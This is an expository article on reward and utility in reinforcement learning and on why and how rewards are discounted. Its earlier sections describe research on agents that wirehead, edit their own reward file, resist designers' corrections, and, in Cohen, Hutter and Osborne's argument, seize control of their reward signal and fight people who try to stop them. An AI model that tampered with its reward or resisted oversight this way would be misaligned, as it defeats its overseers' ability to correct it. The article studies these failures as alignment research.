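Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its customers want speed or care. A fast, rough round of deliveries scores 10 on the speed function and 2 on the care function, while a slow, gentle one scores 6 and 9. If past complaints make the care function 75% likely, the rough round has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, and the gentle one 8.25. The robot therefore chooses the gentle round without receiving a reward. The designer still has to specify what counts as evidence, and a robot that can stop customers from complaining can influence which function seems more likely.

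Dewey also showed that any agent maximises some utility function over histories, for instance one that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it actually would and 0 to the rest. This includes reward maximisers. Moving from rewards to utility over histories therefore gives no protection until somebody picks a good U, and Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a bad one.

### Hibbard's utility over a learned model

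Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to choose U. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from what the model implies about the hidden state of the world. If q is the model and z a possible sequence of its internal states, the utility of a history is

u(h) = Σ P(z given h and q) × u_q(h, z).

Hibbard used his dogs to illustrate how people avoid deluding themselves. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about their happiness. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not his beliefs about the dogs.

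His first formal example has an environment with three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and earns 1 whenever it correctly names the third. This is easy while it watches, because the hidden variable copies a visible one after a delay of one step. The agent can also overwrite its two observations with any values, which makes this a simple version of the delusion box. But the variables usually follow a fixed pattern, with a 1% chance of a break at each step. An agent that has overwritten its observations misses the breaks, so the accuracy of its guesses falls towards 50%, the same as a coin toss. The agent keeps watching because its model predicts this loss.

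Hibbard's result is consistent with Ring and Orseau's, because their agents computed utility from observations alone. His agent also takes its own actions into account, so it knows when it wrote an observation itself. His proof covers only this example, not model-based agents in general. He pointed out that the agent's reason for avoiding the box depends on the environment being partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would not have this reason.

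An accurate model is also hard to get. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepted that his approach requires one, but answered that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. "Wireheading" is the usual name for self-stimulation, after experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire in their brains.

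These papers soon influenced which kinds of agent alignment researchers chose to study. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside reinforcement learning agents in a footnote and assumes a utility function "that encodes value for states of affairs", citing Dewey and Hibbard. One of its reasons is that a reward maximiser may hijack its own reward. Another is that such an agent may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. Ring and Orseau had argued nearly the opposite, that a reward maximiser whose code is part of the world would devote itself to protecting that code. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether the agent knows it has a body, which is a separate question from what it maximises.

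### Judging the future by today's reward function

Hibbard also proved, under some standard assumptions, that an agent able to modify its utility function will choose not to. His reasoning resembles Omohundro's argument about the book-loving agent. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) applied this reasoning to agents that keep a reward function and a discount factor in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

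Suppose a robot is rewarded for delivering parcels, and its reward function is a file on its disk that it can edit. An ordinary reward maximiser values a plan at Σ γ^t R_t(s_t), where s_t is the state at step t and R_t is the function in the file at that step. A plan that begins by editing the file to return 1,000 per step therefore scores higher than any number of deliveries. Everitt and colleagues proposed valuing plans at Σ γ^t R_now(s_t) instead, where R_now is the function in the file when the robot chooses its plan. R_now assigns no reward to a future in which the robot has edited the file and delivers no parcels, so the robot leaves the file alone.

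An agent built this way needs a model that predicts states as well as rewards. It may also resist its designers' attempts to correct the file, for the same reason that it won't edit it. Everitt and colleagues proposed having the agent plan as though its later self would go on pursuing the current function whatever the file contained, so that it gains nothing by guarding the file. This doesn't help with a faulty scanner. If R_now takes scanner readings as input, false readings will score well by the current function too, and the designer again needs something like Hibbard's model of the hidden state.

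### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

The delusion box argument starts with an agent whose objective is reward and that learns it can control its inputs. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) asked what an agent would learn about the source of its reward. They imagined a box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives that number as its reward. All the data fit both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is true by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees. It then has a reason to keep the paper in place and to use whatever resources it can get to stop anyone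 from removing it.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses at least as well as people do, and plan rationally, including when it decides whether an experiment is worth running. It must not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis that the box matters, and the experiment must sacrifice little reward. Some sequence of actions available to the agent must secure the reward, and an advanced enough agent must be able to win against the people trying to stop it.

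The assumption about bias is perhaps the easiest to dispute. People mostly take their evidence to be about distant objects rather than their own retinas, and training could conceivably give a machine the same habit, though nobody has shown that it would. The assumption about available actions is weak for a system that can only send text to one room, and the paper discusses designs that might avoid its conclusion, such as an isolated agent that cares only about a short episode. Discounting also limits the conclusion. With γ = 0.99, everything after step 1,000 carries about 0.004% of the total weight, so the agent has little reason to guard the camera for longer than that. A more basic objection is that a system trained with rewards may not plan to obtain reward at all, which is partly an empirical question.

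### Goals stated in an outdated model

The alternative to reward has its own difficulties, because somebody has to write a function over things that no sensor reports directly. Soares warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine will act as programmed, but that a formal specification might fit human intentions poorly. Hibbard's example used the specification "the environment variable that is not observed", which matched exactly one variable in the learned model. He suggested that a real specification might refer to John Smith's health. The agent would then have to find matches for John Smith and his health in its model, and if it found none, it would fail or keep looking.

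A goal that fits an agent's model of the world may no longer fit when the model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave an early example of this ontology identification problem, which Soares and Fallenstein later illustrated with diamonds. His agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms, but the agent then replaces classical physics with a quantum model. De Blanc acknowledged that rewards avoid the problem because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. He still rejected them, arguing that a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want and that the agent may try to manipulate it.

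He suggested translating the old goal into the new model. Suppose U assigns utilities to states of the old model, and φ converts each new state into a probability distribution over old ones. Applying U to φ's output then assigns utilities to the new states. An algorithm searches for φ and a translation in the other direction that together make the two models' predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will see match as closely as possible.

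De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five. In the best of ten runs, the algorithm matched the two ends exactly and split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third positions. The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if its goal had been the old second position, the same translation would have given the new middle position a utility of about 0.5, a value nobody had chosen. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and offered it as a starting point. It is also too slow for large models.

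### Demski's case for valuing propositions

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, traced part of the problem to the idea that utility belongs to complete worlds, which is part of a view he opposed and called "reductive utility". This view holds that an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, that its utility function assigns each configuration a number, and that a computer could approximate this number to any desired accuracy. Under this view, an agent that values beauty would need a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

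Demski's main objection is that the reductive view excludes some preferences that are easy to state but not computable. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program could check each day in turn and output 10 when it finds a press. If the button is never pressed, the program would search forever, because no finite number of days without a press rules out a later one.

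He preferred a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which assigns probabilities and values directly to propositions. It doesn't require complete worlds to exist, because any description might admit more detail. The values only have to fit together. For any propositions A and B,

V(A) = P(B given A) × V(A and B) + P(not B given A) × V(A and not B).

The walker with the umbrella, for instance, can value "leave it at home" at 4 without describing the rest of the universe. The agent with the button can do something similar. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability of never pressing the button and spreads the other 80% over the days, giving each day half the probability of the day before. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. This falls to 3.3 after one day without a press, and to 0 after two. The agent can update these numbers without ever finding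 out whether it will press the button, though an agent with these beliefs would press it at once for the full 10.

A reviewer of the post agreed that changing world-models are a real problem but thought the alternative was only a hint of a solution, since it doesn't specify what language the propositions are in or how values change with new evidence. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and gave a case where the new theory doesn't help. If a randomly chosen program determines when the button gets pressed, the probability that it ever gets pressed is also uncomputable. Demski answered that he didn't want to exclude any preferences people might rationally have, and conceded that he had not yet tested whether a theory this broad would be useful.

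Demski also wanted to go beyond Jeffrey and Bolker by using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims the agent has not yet proved. But an agent that reasons this way might put off pressing a button forever while staying confident that it will eventually press it. Demski considered this an alignment problem in its own right.

### AIXI with a general utility function

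In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced AIXI's discounted return with a utility function over histories. They cited Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's conclusion as a reason, noting that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators chose.

A theorem guarantees that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Discounting makes ordinary returns continuous when rewards are bounded. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, with no discounting. It should press the button at some point, but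 waiting another step is always better. Demski's button preferences are also discontinuous, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

AIXI's beliefs create a further difficulty. Some of the programs it considers produce a few observations and then nothing more, and no algorithm can filter them all out. A program might give a 50% chance that the next observation is "0" and a 30% chance that it is "1", leaving 20% unassigned. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing 20% as the chance that the agent dies. A designer who accepts this interpretation has to assign utilities to histories that end, as well as those that continue forever. The interpretation also gives agents whose rewards are all negative a reason to seek death, since death counts as a reward of 0.

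Wyeth and Hutter suggest reading the missing probability as ignorance rather than death. The hypothesis doesn't specify what happens next, so the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability and assumes the worst. They proved that this gives AIXI's usual value if the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, because the worst continuation is then a reward of 0 for ever, which adds nothing to the value, just as death would.

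If 0 is not a possible reward, the two readings can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The rewards are weighted ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If ending means death, always taking the risky action is worth ⅔ and always taking the safe one is worth 1. If it means ignorance, the worst possible continuation still gives 1 per step, so always taking the risky action is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers it.

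The pessimistic reading also has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function and the environment's probabilities from below, a program can also approximate the best achievable value from below. This is not true in general if missing probability means death. Wyeth and Hutter, who call their analysis exploratory, know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of dying, but they also say that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Their theorems allow a user to give AIXI any continuous utility function over its actions and inputs, including one that depends only on the inputs. An agent whose utility depends only on its inputs would still have reason to use Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

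## Why reinforcement learning adds up and discounts rewards

Like most reinforcement learning agents, AIXI adds up its rewards and usually gives later ones less weight. This formula is older than the field, and researchers have given several reasons for it. Some are claims about what is worth having, and others are that the formula makes a calculation possible or fast. Whether an agent's discount factor shows how much the distant future matters depends on which kind of reason was used to choose it.

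### Economics, dynamic programming and animal learning

In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed the discounted utility model, which scores a plan by a weighted sum of the utility it yields at each moment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that economists and computer scientists use it widely despite many criticisms. One criticism is that people don't behave as the model predicts. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, quotes a review of the evidence on human behaviour which concluded that the model "has little empirical support".

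In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman studied problems in which each decision affects the options for the next, and called his method dynamic programming. His Markov decision process came from the practical question of when to replace a piece of equipment. Such a process may have no natural end, so its total reward can be infinite. Two remedies were available by the early 1960s. According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021), Ronald Howard examined the average reward per step in 1960, and in 1962 David Blackwell turned to the discounted total, which Bellman had already studied.

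The idea of learning from reward came from experiments on animals. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes how Edward Thorndike shut cats in latched boxes with food outside. The first cat to escape the simplest box needed 160 seconds, but by its 24th trial it got out within 6. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a formula for a related kind of learning, in which an animal comes to expect food or a shock after a signal. In the notation of reinforcement learning it is

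V ← V + α(r − V),

where V is the reward the animal expects, r is the reward that arrives, and α is a learning rate. With α = 0.3 and food worth 1, the expectation rises from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.51, then to 0.66. Once the animal fully expects the food, r − V is zero and it learns nothing more.

This formula contains no future rewards, so it has nothing to add up or discount. Reinforcement learning includes them by replacing r, the current reward, with r + γV(next state), which adds the discounted value of the next state. This sum comes from Bellman's work.

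### Splitting a long problem into single steps

A discounted return has a convenient structure. Taking γ out of every term after the first gives

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …) = r₀ + γG₁.

The return from now on is therefore the immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Let V(s) be the highest expected return available from state s. Since the best plan must continue in the best way from wherever its first action leads,

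V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ given s, a) × V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation. An agent that knows V has to compare only its immediate options, because V already includes everything that happens later.

Rawat illustrates the equation with a small version of the replacement problem. A bus engine has either low or high mileage, and each period a manager keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time it has high mileage the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and gives a low-mileage engine the next period. With γ = 0.9, the best achievable returns are V(low) = 5.34 and V(high) = 4.31. At high mileage, keeping the engine is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08, and replacing it is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 =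 4.31, so the manager should replace it.

Bellman calculated that a problem with ten stages and ten options at each has 10¹⁰ possible plans, which would take about 2.8 million hours to check at one per second. If each stage has ten possible states, a planner who works backwards with the Bellman equation makes only 1,000 comparisons (10 stages × 10 states × 10 options).

This works because rewards are added up, and it would work equally well with γ = 1 in a problem with a fixed end. But adding up rewards also implies that the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The machine that is useless until all ten parts arrive breaks this rule unless the state includes the number of deliveries, which makes the problem larger. The reward hypothesis is the claim that sums of rewards can capture every goal, and the debate over it covers the general question of which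 preferences such sums can express.

### Keeping the total finite

Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step for ever and another earns 2. Both totals are infinite, so the sum of rewards can't show that the second policy is better. Discounting solves this when no reward exceeds some limit R. The largest possible return S then consists of R now and γ times the same thing from the next step on, so

S = R + γS, which gives S = R / (1 − γ).

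With R = 1, no return can exceed 10 at γ = 0.9 or 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the two policies above now have returns of 10 and 20, which rank them correctly.

*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains the discount factor γ as a way to prevent infinite values. This reason doesn't determine a particular value for γ, because any number below 1 will do. It also applies only to tasks that never end, since the total reward in a task that ends, such as a chess game, is finite anyway.

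### Why repeated updates converge

The Bellman equation defines V in terms of itself, so a planner can't find V just by evaluating the right-hand side. The usual method, value iteration, starts with a guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. In 1965 Blackwell proved that with γ below 1 this converges to the correct values from any bounded starting guess.

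Suppose the current guess is wrong by at most e in every state. The right-hand side of the equation uses this guess only in the average over next states, so that average is also wrong by at most e. The equation multiplies the average by γ, so each option's total is wrong by at most γe, and so is the highest total. Each update therefore reduces the largest error to at most γ times what it was.

For the bus engine, starting from a guess of zero, the first three updates are as follows.

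| Update | V(low) | V(high) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 5.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.34 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.4 | 3.91 |
| 3 | 1.873 | 0.886 | 3.47 |

In the second update, a low-mileage engine is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.54. At high mileage, keeping the engine gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 and replacing it gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4. So the manager already has the right policy after two updates, although the values are still far too low.

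A higher γ slows this down. Cutting the largest error to a tenth takes at most 22 updates with γ = 0.9, but that limit rises to about 230 with γ = 0.99 and 2,300 with γ = 0.999. With γ = 1 the argument gives no guarantee, and the engine's values would keep rising by about 0.5 per update forever. Programmers therefore have a reason to prefer a lower discount factor even when they care just as much about later rewards as about earlier ones.

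### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Discounting can also describe a fact about the world. Suppose an agent doesn't discount, but after each step the process ends with probability 1 − γ, and the agent then receives nothing more. It collects the first reward for certain. It collects the second only if the process survives one step, which has probability γ, and the third only if it survives two, which has probability γ². The expected total is therefore

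r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γ^t r_t,

which is the ordinary discounted return. When rewards are uncertain, the same reasoning applies to their expected values.

The delivery robot with γ = 0.9 valued ten parcels at step 10 at 3.49. A robot that doesn't discount, but breaks down with probability 0.1 after each step, has a 34.9% chance of getting that far. It also values the trip at 10 × 0.349 = 3.49, so it makes the same choice. Such a robot lasts 1/(1 − γ) = 10 steps on average, and people often use this number as a rough measure of how far ahead a discounting agent looks.

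The equivalence holds only if the risk is the same at every step and doesn't depend on what the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher give examples of the risk, such as a person shutting down a robot or bad weather stopping an engine, and warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate if the risk depends on states or actions. If the robot could halve its risk of breakdown by driving slowly, it would have a reason to do so, but an agent that discounts by a fixed 0.9 would not, because its actions can't change γ.

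### Sticking to a plan

Constant-rate discounting also keeps an agent from changing its mind merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how humans do this. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day.

Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal. It gives a reward that is d days away a weight of 1/(1 + κd), where a higher κ means less patience. With κ = 0.2:

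| | $100 | $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen 30 days ahead | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 | $110 |
| Seen on the day | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 | $100 |

With constant-rate discounting at γ = 0.9 per day, the $100 has the higher discounted value both times: 4.24 versus 4.20 in advance, and 100 versus 99 on the day. Waiting multiplies both values by the same factor, so it can't change which is larger.

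In 1955 Robert Strotz showed that constant-rate discounting is the only consistent rule among those where a reward's weight depends only on its delay. A preference between two rewards a day apart is sure to stay the same as time passes only if the ratio of their weights is the same however far away the rewards are. If each day's weight is γ times the previous day's, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on.

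Lattimore and Hutter extended this result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent is consistent if and only if, at each age, its weights for the remaining steps are proportional to the weights it first gave those steps. An agent that counts all rewards up to step 1,000 equally and ignores the rest therefore sticks to its plans. An agent that always looks 1,000 steps ahead may not, because at each step it starts to care about a reward it previously ignored. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime to avoid this problem.

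An agent that keeps changing its plan can end up with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a reward only once, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If it cares only about the current step and the next, it plans to wait one step and take the 2/3. At the second step it prefers to wait for the 3/4, and it keeps postponing in this way forever. An agent with γ = 0.9 compares the discounted values 0.5, 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, 0.81 × 3/4 = 0.61 and 0.729 × 4/5 = 0.58, and takes the 3/4 at the third step as planned.

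Lattimore and Hutter add that many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom have serious problems, presumably because few strategic games have rewards arranged like this. They also proved that small departures from consistency do little harm, so rounding errors in the weights are not a concern. An agent that knows it will become impatient can also plan for this, for instance by giving up some reward to commit itself in advance.

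Consistency determines the shape of the discounting but not the rate. Agents with γ = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 (no discounting) are all consistent.

### Less noise, more bias

So far the planner has known all the probabilities. A learning system usually doesn't, and has to estimate the value of its policy from the returns it gets in sample runs. These returns vary by chance. If each reward has independent noise with variance 1, the noise in the term γ^t r_t has variance γ^2t, and the whole return has variance

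1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²).

This is 5.3 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.99, so the learner with γ = 0.99 needs almost ten times as many runs to reach the same precision.

A lower γ reduces the noise by partly ignoring later rewards, which biases the estimate if those rewards matter as much as early ones. A policy that earns 1 on each of 100 steps has a total reward of 100, but its discounted return with γ = 0.9 is about 10. The bias is harmless if it affects all policies alike, but not if it changes how the policies rank, as it did for the robot with γ = 0.7 that delivered one parcel when it could have delivered ten.

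Dewanto and Gallagher tested this trade-off with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. In a small navigation task, values of γ below about 0.83 led to worse policies, while higher values slowed learning. They also cite a theoretical result by Petrik and Scherrer that when rewards are rare, lowering γ below its critical level is likely to improve performance, because expected returns become easier to approximate. A programmer can therefore have good reason to discount later rewards heavily in training, even when the task depends on them.

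### Which reasons are about value

Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discounting that is part of the environment from "artificial" discounting, which is part of the solution method. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a designer with unlimited data and computing power would still discount. Such a designer would not need discounting to speed up convergence or reduce noise in estimates, but would still need it to account for a real 10% risk of breakdown at each step or an interest rate of about 11% per step. Both examples correspond to γ = 0.9, because the breakdown risk is 1 − γ and the interest rate is (1 − γ)/γ.

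Discounting can keep the total reward finite when rewards continue forever, so that totals can be compared. Unlimited computing power wouldn't make infinite totals comparable, but endless series of rewards can also be compared by their averages. Consistency is a standard for preferences, but it doesn't favour any particular discount factor γ. Adding up rewards makes planning easier, but it also rules out some preferences.

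Economists generally treat the discount factor as a fact about a person's preferences, and Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms in 1960. Rawat observes that in reinforcement learning it is often a number that the user tunes. Pitis writes that researchers have historically used a fixed rate for practical reasons, and that nobody had established that it suits general purposes such as modelling human preferences. Hutter and Shane Legg pointed out that an explicit discount is unnecessary, because the environment can include a preference for early rewards or a risk of losing them. Lattimore and Hutter found this elegant, but noted that a separate discount lets the designer directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

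Designers can also use discounting to state a goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook, gives the example of a cart that must keep a pole upright. In one design, the only reward is −1 when the pole falls, which ends the attempt. Without discounting, every fall scores −1, however long the pole stayed up. With γ = 0.9, a fall after 10 steps scores −0.35 and a fall after 50 steps scores −0.005, so the agent learns to balance for longer. A reward of 1 for every step upright, with no discounting, would give it the same incentive. A low discount factor in the first design therefore doesn't mean that anyone considers the future unimportant.

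Choosing γ for convenience becomes a problem when it changes what the agent does. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack dating back to Bellman", although Samuelson's model is two decades older. The paper describes an agent in a corridor with positions 0 to 5, where 5 is the goal. Walking there from position 0 costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps, 15 in all, and then the costs stop. Pushing against the wall at position 0 costs 1 per step for ever. Without discounting, the agent should walk. With γ = 0.9, walking costs 11.4 and pushing against the wall costs 10, so the agent stays at the wall. This would be sensible if the agent really faced a 10% chance of stopping at each step, but it is a mistake if somebody chose 0.9 to speed up the computation.

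### Average reward

Howard's alternative has no discount factor. It ranks policies by their average reward per step in the long run,

r̄(π) = the limit, as T grows, of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)] / T.

A manager who replaces each bus engine at high mileage has a low-mileage engine in two periods out of three, so the average reward is (2 × 1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5 per period. A manager who never replaces the engine ends up with 0.2 per period. With discounting, replacing engines is better only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.61. A less patient manager keeps the worn engine forever, because replacement costs money now and the benefit comes later.

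The critical value of γ differs from problem to problem. Suppose the delivery robot can repeat either a five-step round that gives a reward of 5 at the end or a ten-step round that gives 20. The long round averages 2 per step, compared with 1 for the short round. Over ten steps, the short round is worth 5γ⁵ + 5γ¹⁰ and the long one 20γ¹⁰, so the robot picks the long round only if γ⁵ is above 1/3, or γ above 0.80. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with the same threshold, in which an agent with a lower γ chooses a worse loop past a printer. It also cites a result by Schwartz that, for any discount factor below 1, there is some problem in which an agent may miss the best policy.

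*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Sridhar Mahadevan, considered average reward more appropriate than discounted reward for cyclical tasks, though researchers had studied discounting much more. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argued that discounting is fundamentally unsuited to continuing tasks, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre, when the agent uses function approximation. Such an agent represents its policy with a limited set of parameters, for instance in a neural network, so it can't choose its action separately for every possible state.

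Their argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy as one with the highest discounted return from every state. Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proved that such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action in each state freely, which it often can't do with function approximation.

Suppose a robot shuttles between an east and a west depot that look identical to its camera, so it must use the same loading bay at both. The left bay yields 10 parcels in the east and none in the west. The right bay yields none in the east and 11 in the west. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

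| Policy | Starting in the east | Starting in the west | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the left bay | 52.6 | 47.4 | 5 |
| Always the right bay | 52.1 | 57.9 | 5.5 |

The left bay is better when starting from the east and the right bay is better when starting from the west, so neither policy is optimal by the usual definition. The right bay has the higher average reward.

A discounted return still ranks every gamble, as noted earlier. For a robot that always starts in the east, the left bay scores 0.5 higher. The ranking of policies is incomplete only because the definition compares them from every state at once. Naik and colleagues considered scoring policies from the starting state alone, but objected that this gives too much weight to the beginning of a task that never ends. In the example, the left bay scores higher from the east only because its first load comes one step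 sooner, even though the robot then earns less per step for ever.

They also considered weighting each state by the share of time the robot spends there. It spends half its time at each depot, so the left bay scores (52.6 + 47.4)/2 = 50 and the right bay scores 55. These are the average rewards divided by 1 − γ. The same holds for any γ below 1, so this score ranks policies in the same order as the average reward, and the discount factor doesn't affect which is best. But common algorithms such as Q-learning instead choose the action with the highest discounted value from the current state, so γ still affects their choice.

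Another option is to raise γ above the critical value. Naik and colleagues replied that nobody knows this value in advance, because it depends on how long actions take to have their effects, and that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, by Sutton and Barto, presents average reward as the setting for continuing tasks, followed by a section called "Deprecating the Discounted Setting". Sutton also co-wrote the paper with Naik, so the book and the paper are not independent support for this view.

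The paper's title overstates its argument. Some discounted methods maximise a definite quantity, the expected return averaged over the starting states, as Dewanto and Gallagher describe. Maximising that quantity is an optimisation problem, even if one rejects it as a goal for an endless task. Naik and colleagues also accept that the objection doesn't apply to tasks with separate episodes. Many training tasks are episodic in this sense, although Naik and colleagues regard those with very long episodes as episodic in name only.

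Average reward also has drawbacks. It ignores anything that happens only finitely often, so a manager who runs worn engines for a million periods and then adopts the best policy still averages 0.5. Average reward is not a continuous utility function in Wyeth and Hutter's terms, because no finite part of a history determines the average. The simple form of value iteration may not converge for it, and some average-reward algorithms have to assume that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.

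For tasks that end, the usual model adds a final state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Every policy then averages 0 per step, so the robot's two options, one parcel now or ten later, tie. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest modelling the task as one that restarts after each episode, but the better option can then depend on how long a restart takes. If the next episode begins at once, choosing the single parcel each time averages 1 parcel per step, while choosing the van gives 10 parcels in 11 steps, or 0.91 per step. If restarting takes one extra step, the single parcel averages 0.5 per step and the van 0.83.

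## How rewards and discount factors are set in practice

Nota and Thomas (2019) wrote in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that almost all leading reinforcement learning implementations discounted rewards, because it is hard to estimate how an action affects rewards in the far future. But few practical tasks have a discounted total as their real objective. Someone who judges a finished system usually counts games won or parcels delivered, and a parcel delivered in the afternoon counts as much as one delivered in the morning. In such cases, the discount factor γ is a setting in the training program rather than part of the task, and much of the code in common use applies the discounting only partially.

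### A fact about a person or a setting in a program

Rawat contrasts treating γ as a preference with treating it as a number to tune. This contrast is part of a broader difference between economists, who mostly try to infer what people want from what they do, and engineers, who mostly write the reward function themselves and look for a policy that scores well on it.

With the costs given earlier, replacing worn bus engines pays only if γ is above about 0.61. An economist who knew the costs and saw the manager run worn engines for years could infer that the manager's discount factor was below 0.61. An engineer whose program recommended keeping worn engines in service would probably decide that γ was too low and raise it.

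Booth, Knox and colleagues noted in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that γ is formally part of the environment's description, but that people typically choose it to give the algorithm a workable horizon. The paper treats γ as a setting of the algorithm, like the learning rate.

### Planning less far ahead than the task requires

One reason to choose a low γ is a shortage of data. Suppose a robot can either take a sure reward of 1 or give it up to take another route. It has driven that route twice, and both times it reached a district that seemed to give 0.1 more reward per step forever. With γ = 0.99, the district is worth 0.1 × 0.99/0.01 = 9.9, so the robot gives up the sure reward because of two trips. With γ = 0.5, the district is worth 0.1, so the robot takes the 1. If the two trips were a fluke, the robot with γ = 0.5 does better, even for an owner who cares about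 long-run reward.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) analyses this case. It separates the discount factor that defines success, γ_eval, from the one the planner uses, γ. The planner estimates the transition probabilities from data and then finds the best policy for those estimates.

For a fixed reward function, the discount factor γ affects how many policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. With γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent always takes the largest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ rises. With γ close enough to 1, it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, unless every state offers the same top reward. For a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.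 A planner with little data and many candidate policies is likely to overfit by picking one that fits chance features of its sample.

If n is the number of observations of each action in each state, and R the largest possible reward, then with high probability the planner loses at most

(γ_eval − γ)R / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(L / 2n),

where L is a term that grows slowly with the number of candidate policies. The first part is the cost of short-sightedness, and it vanishes when γ = γ_eval. The second is the cost of errors in the estimates. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 2R/(1 − γ)² by 100, while more data shrinks the square root. The formula is a poor guide to the size of the loss, though. With γ_eval = 0.99, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first part alone is 90, when no policy can earn more than 100.

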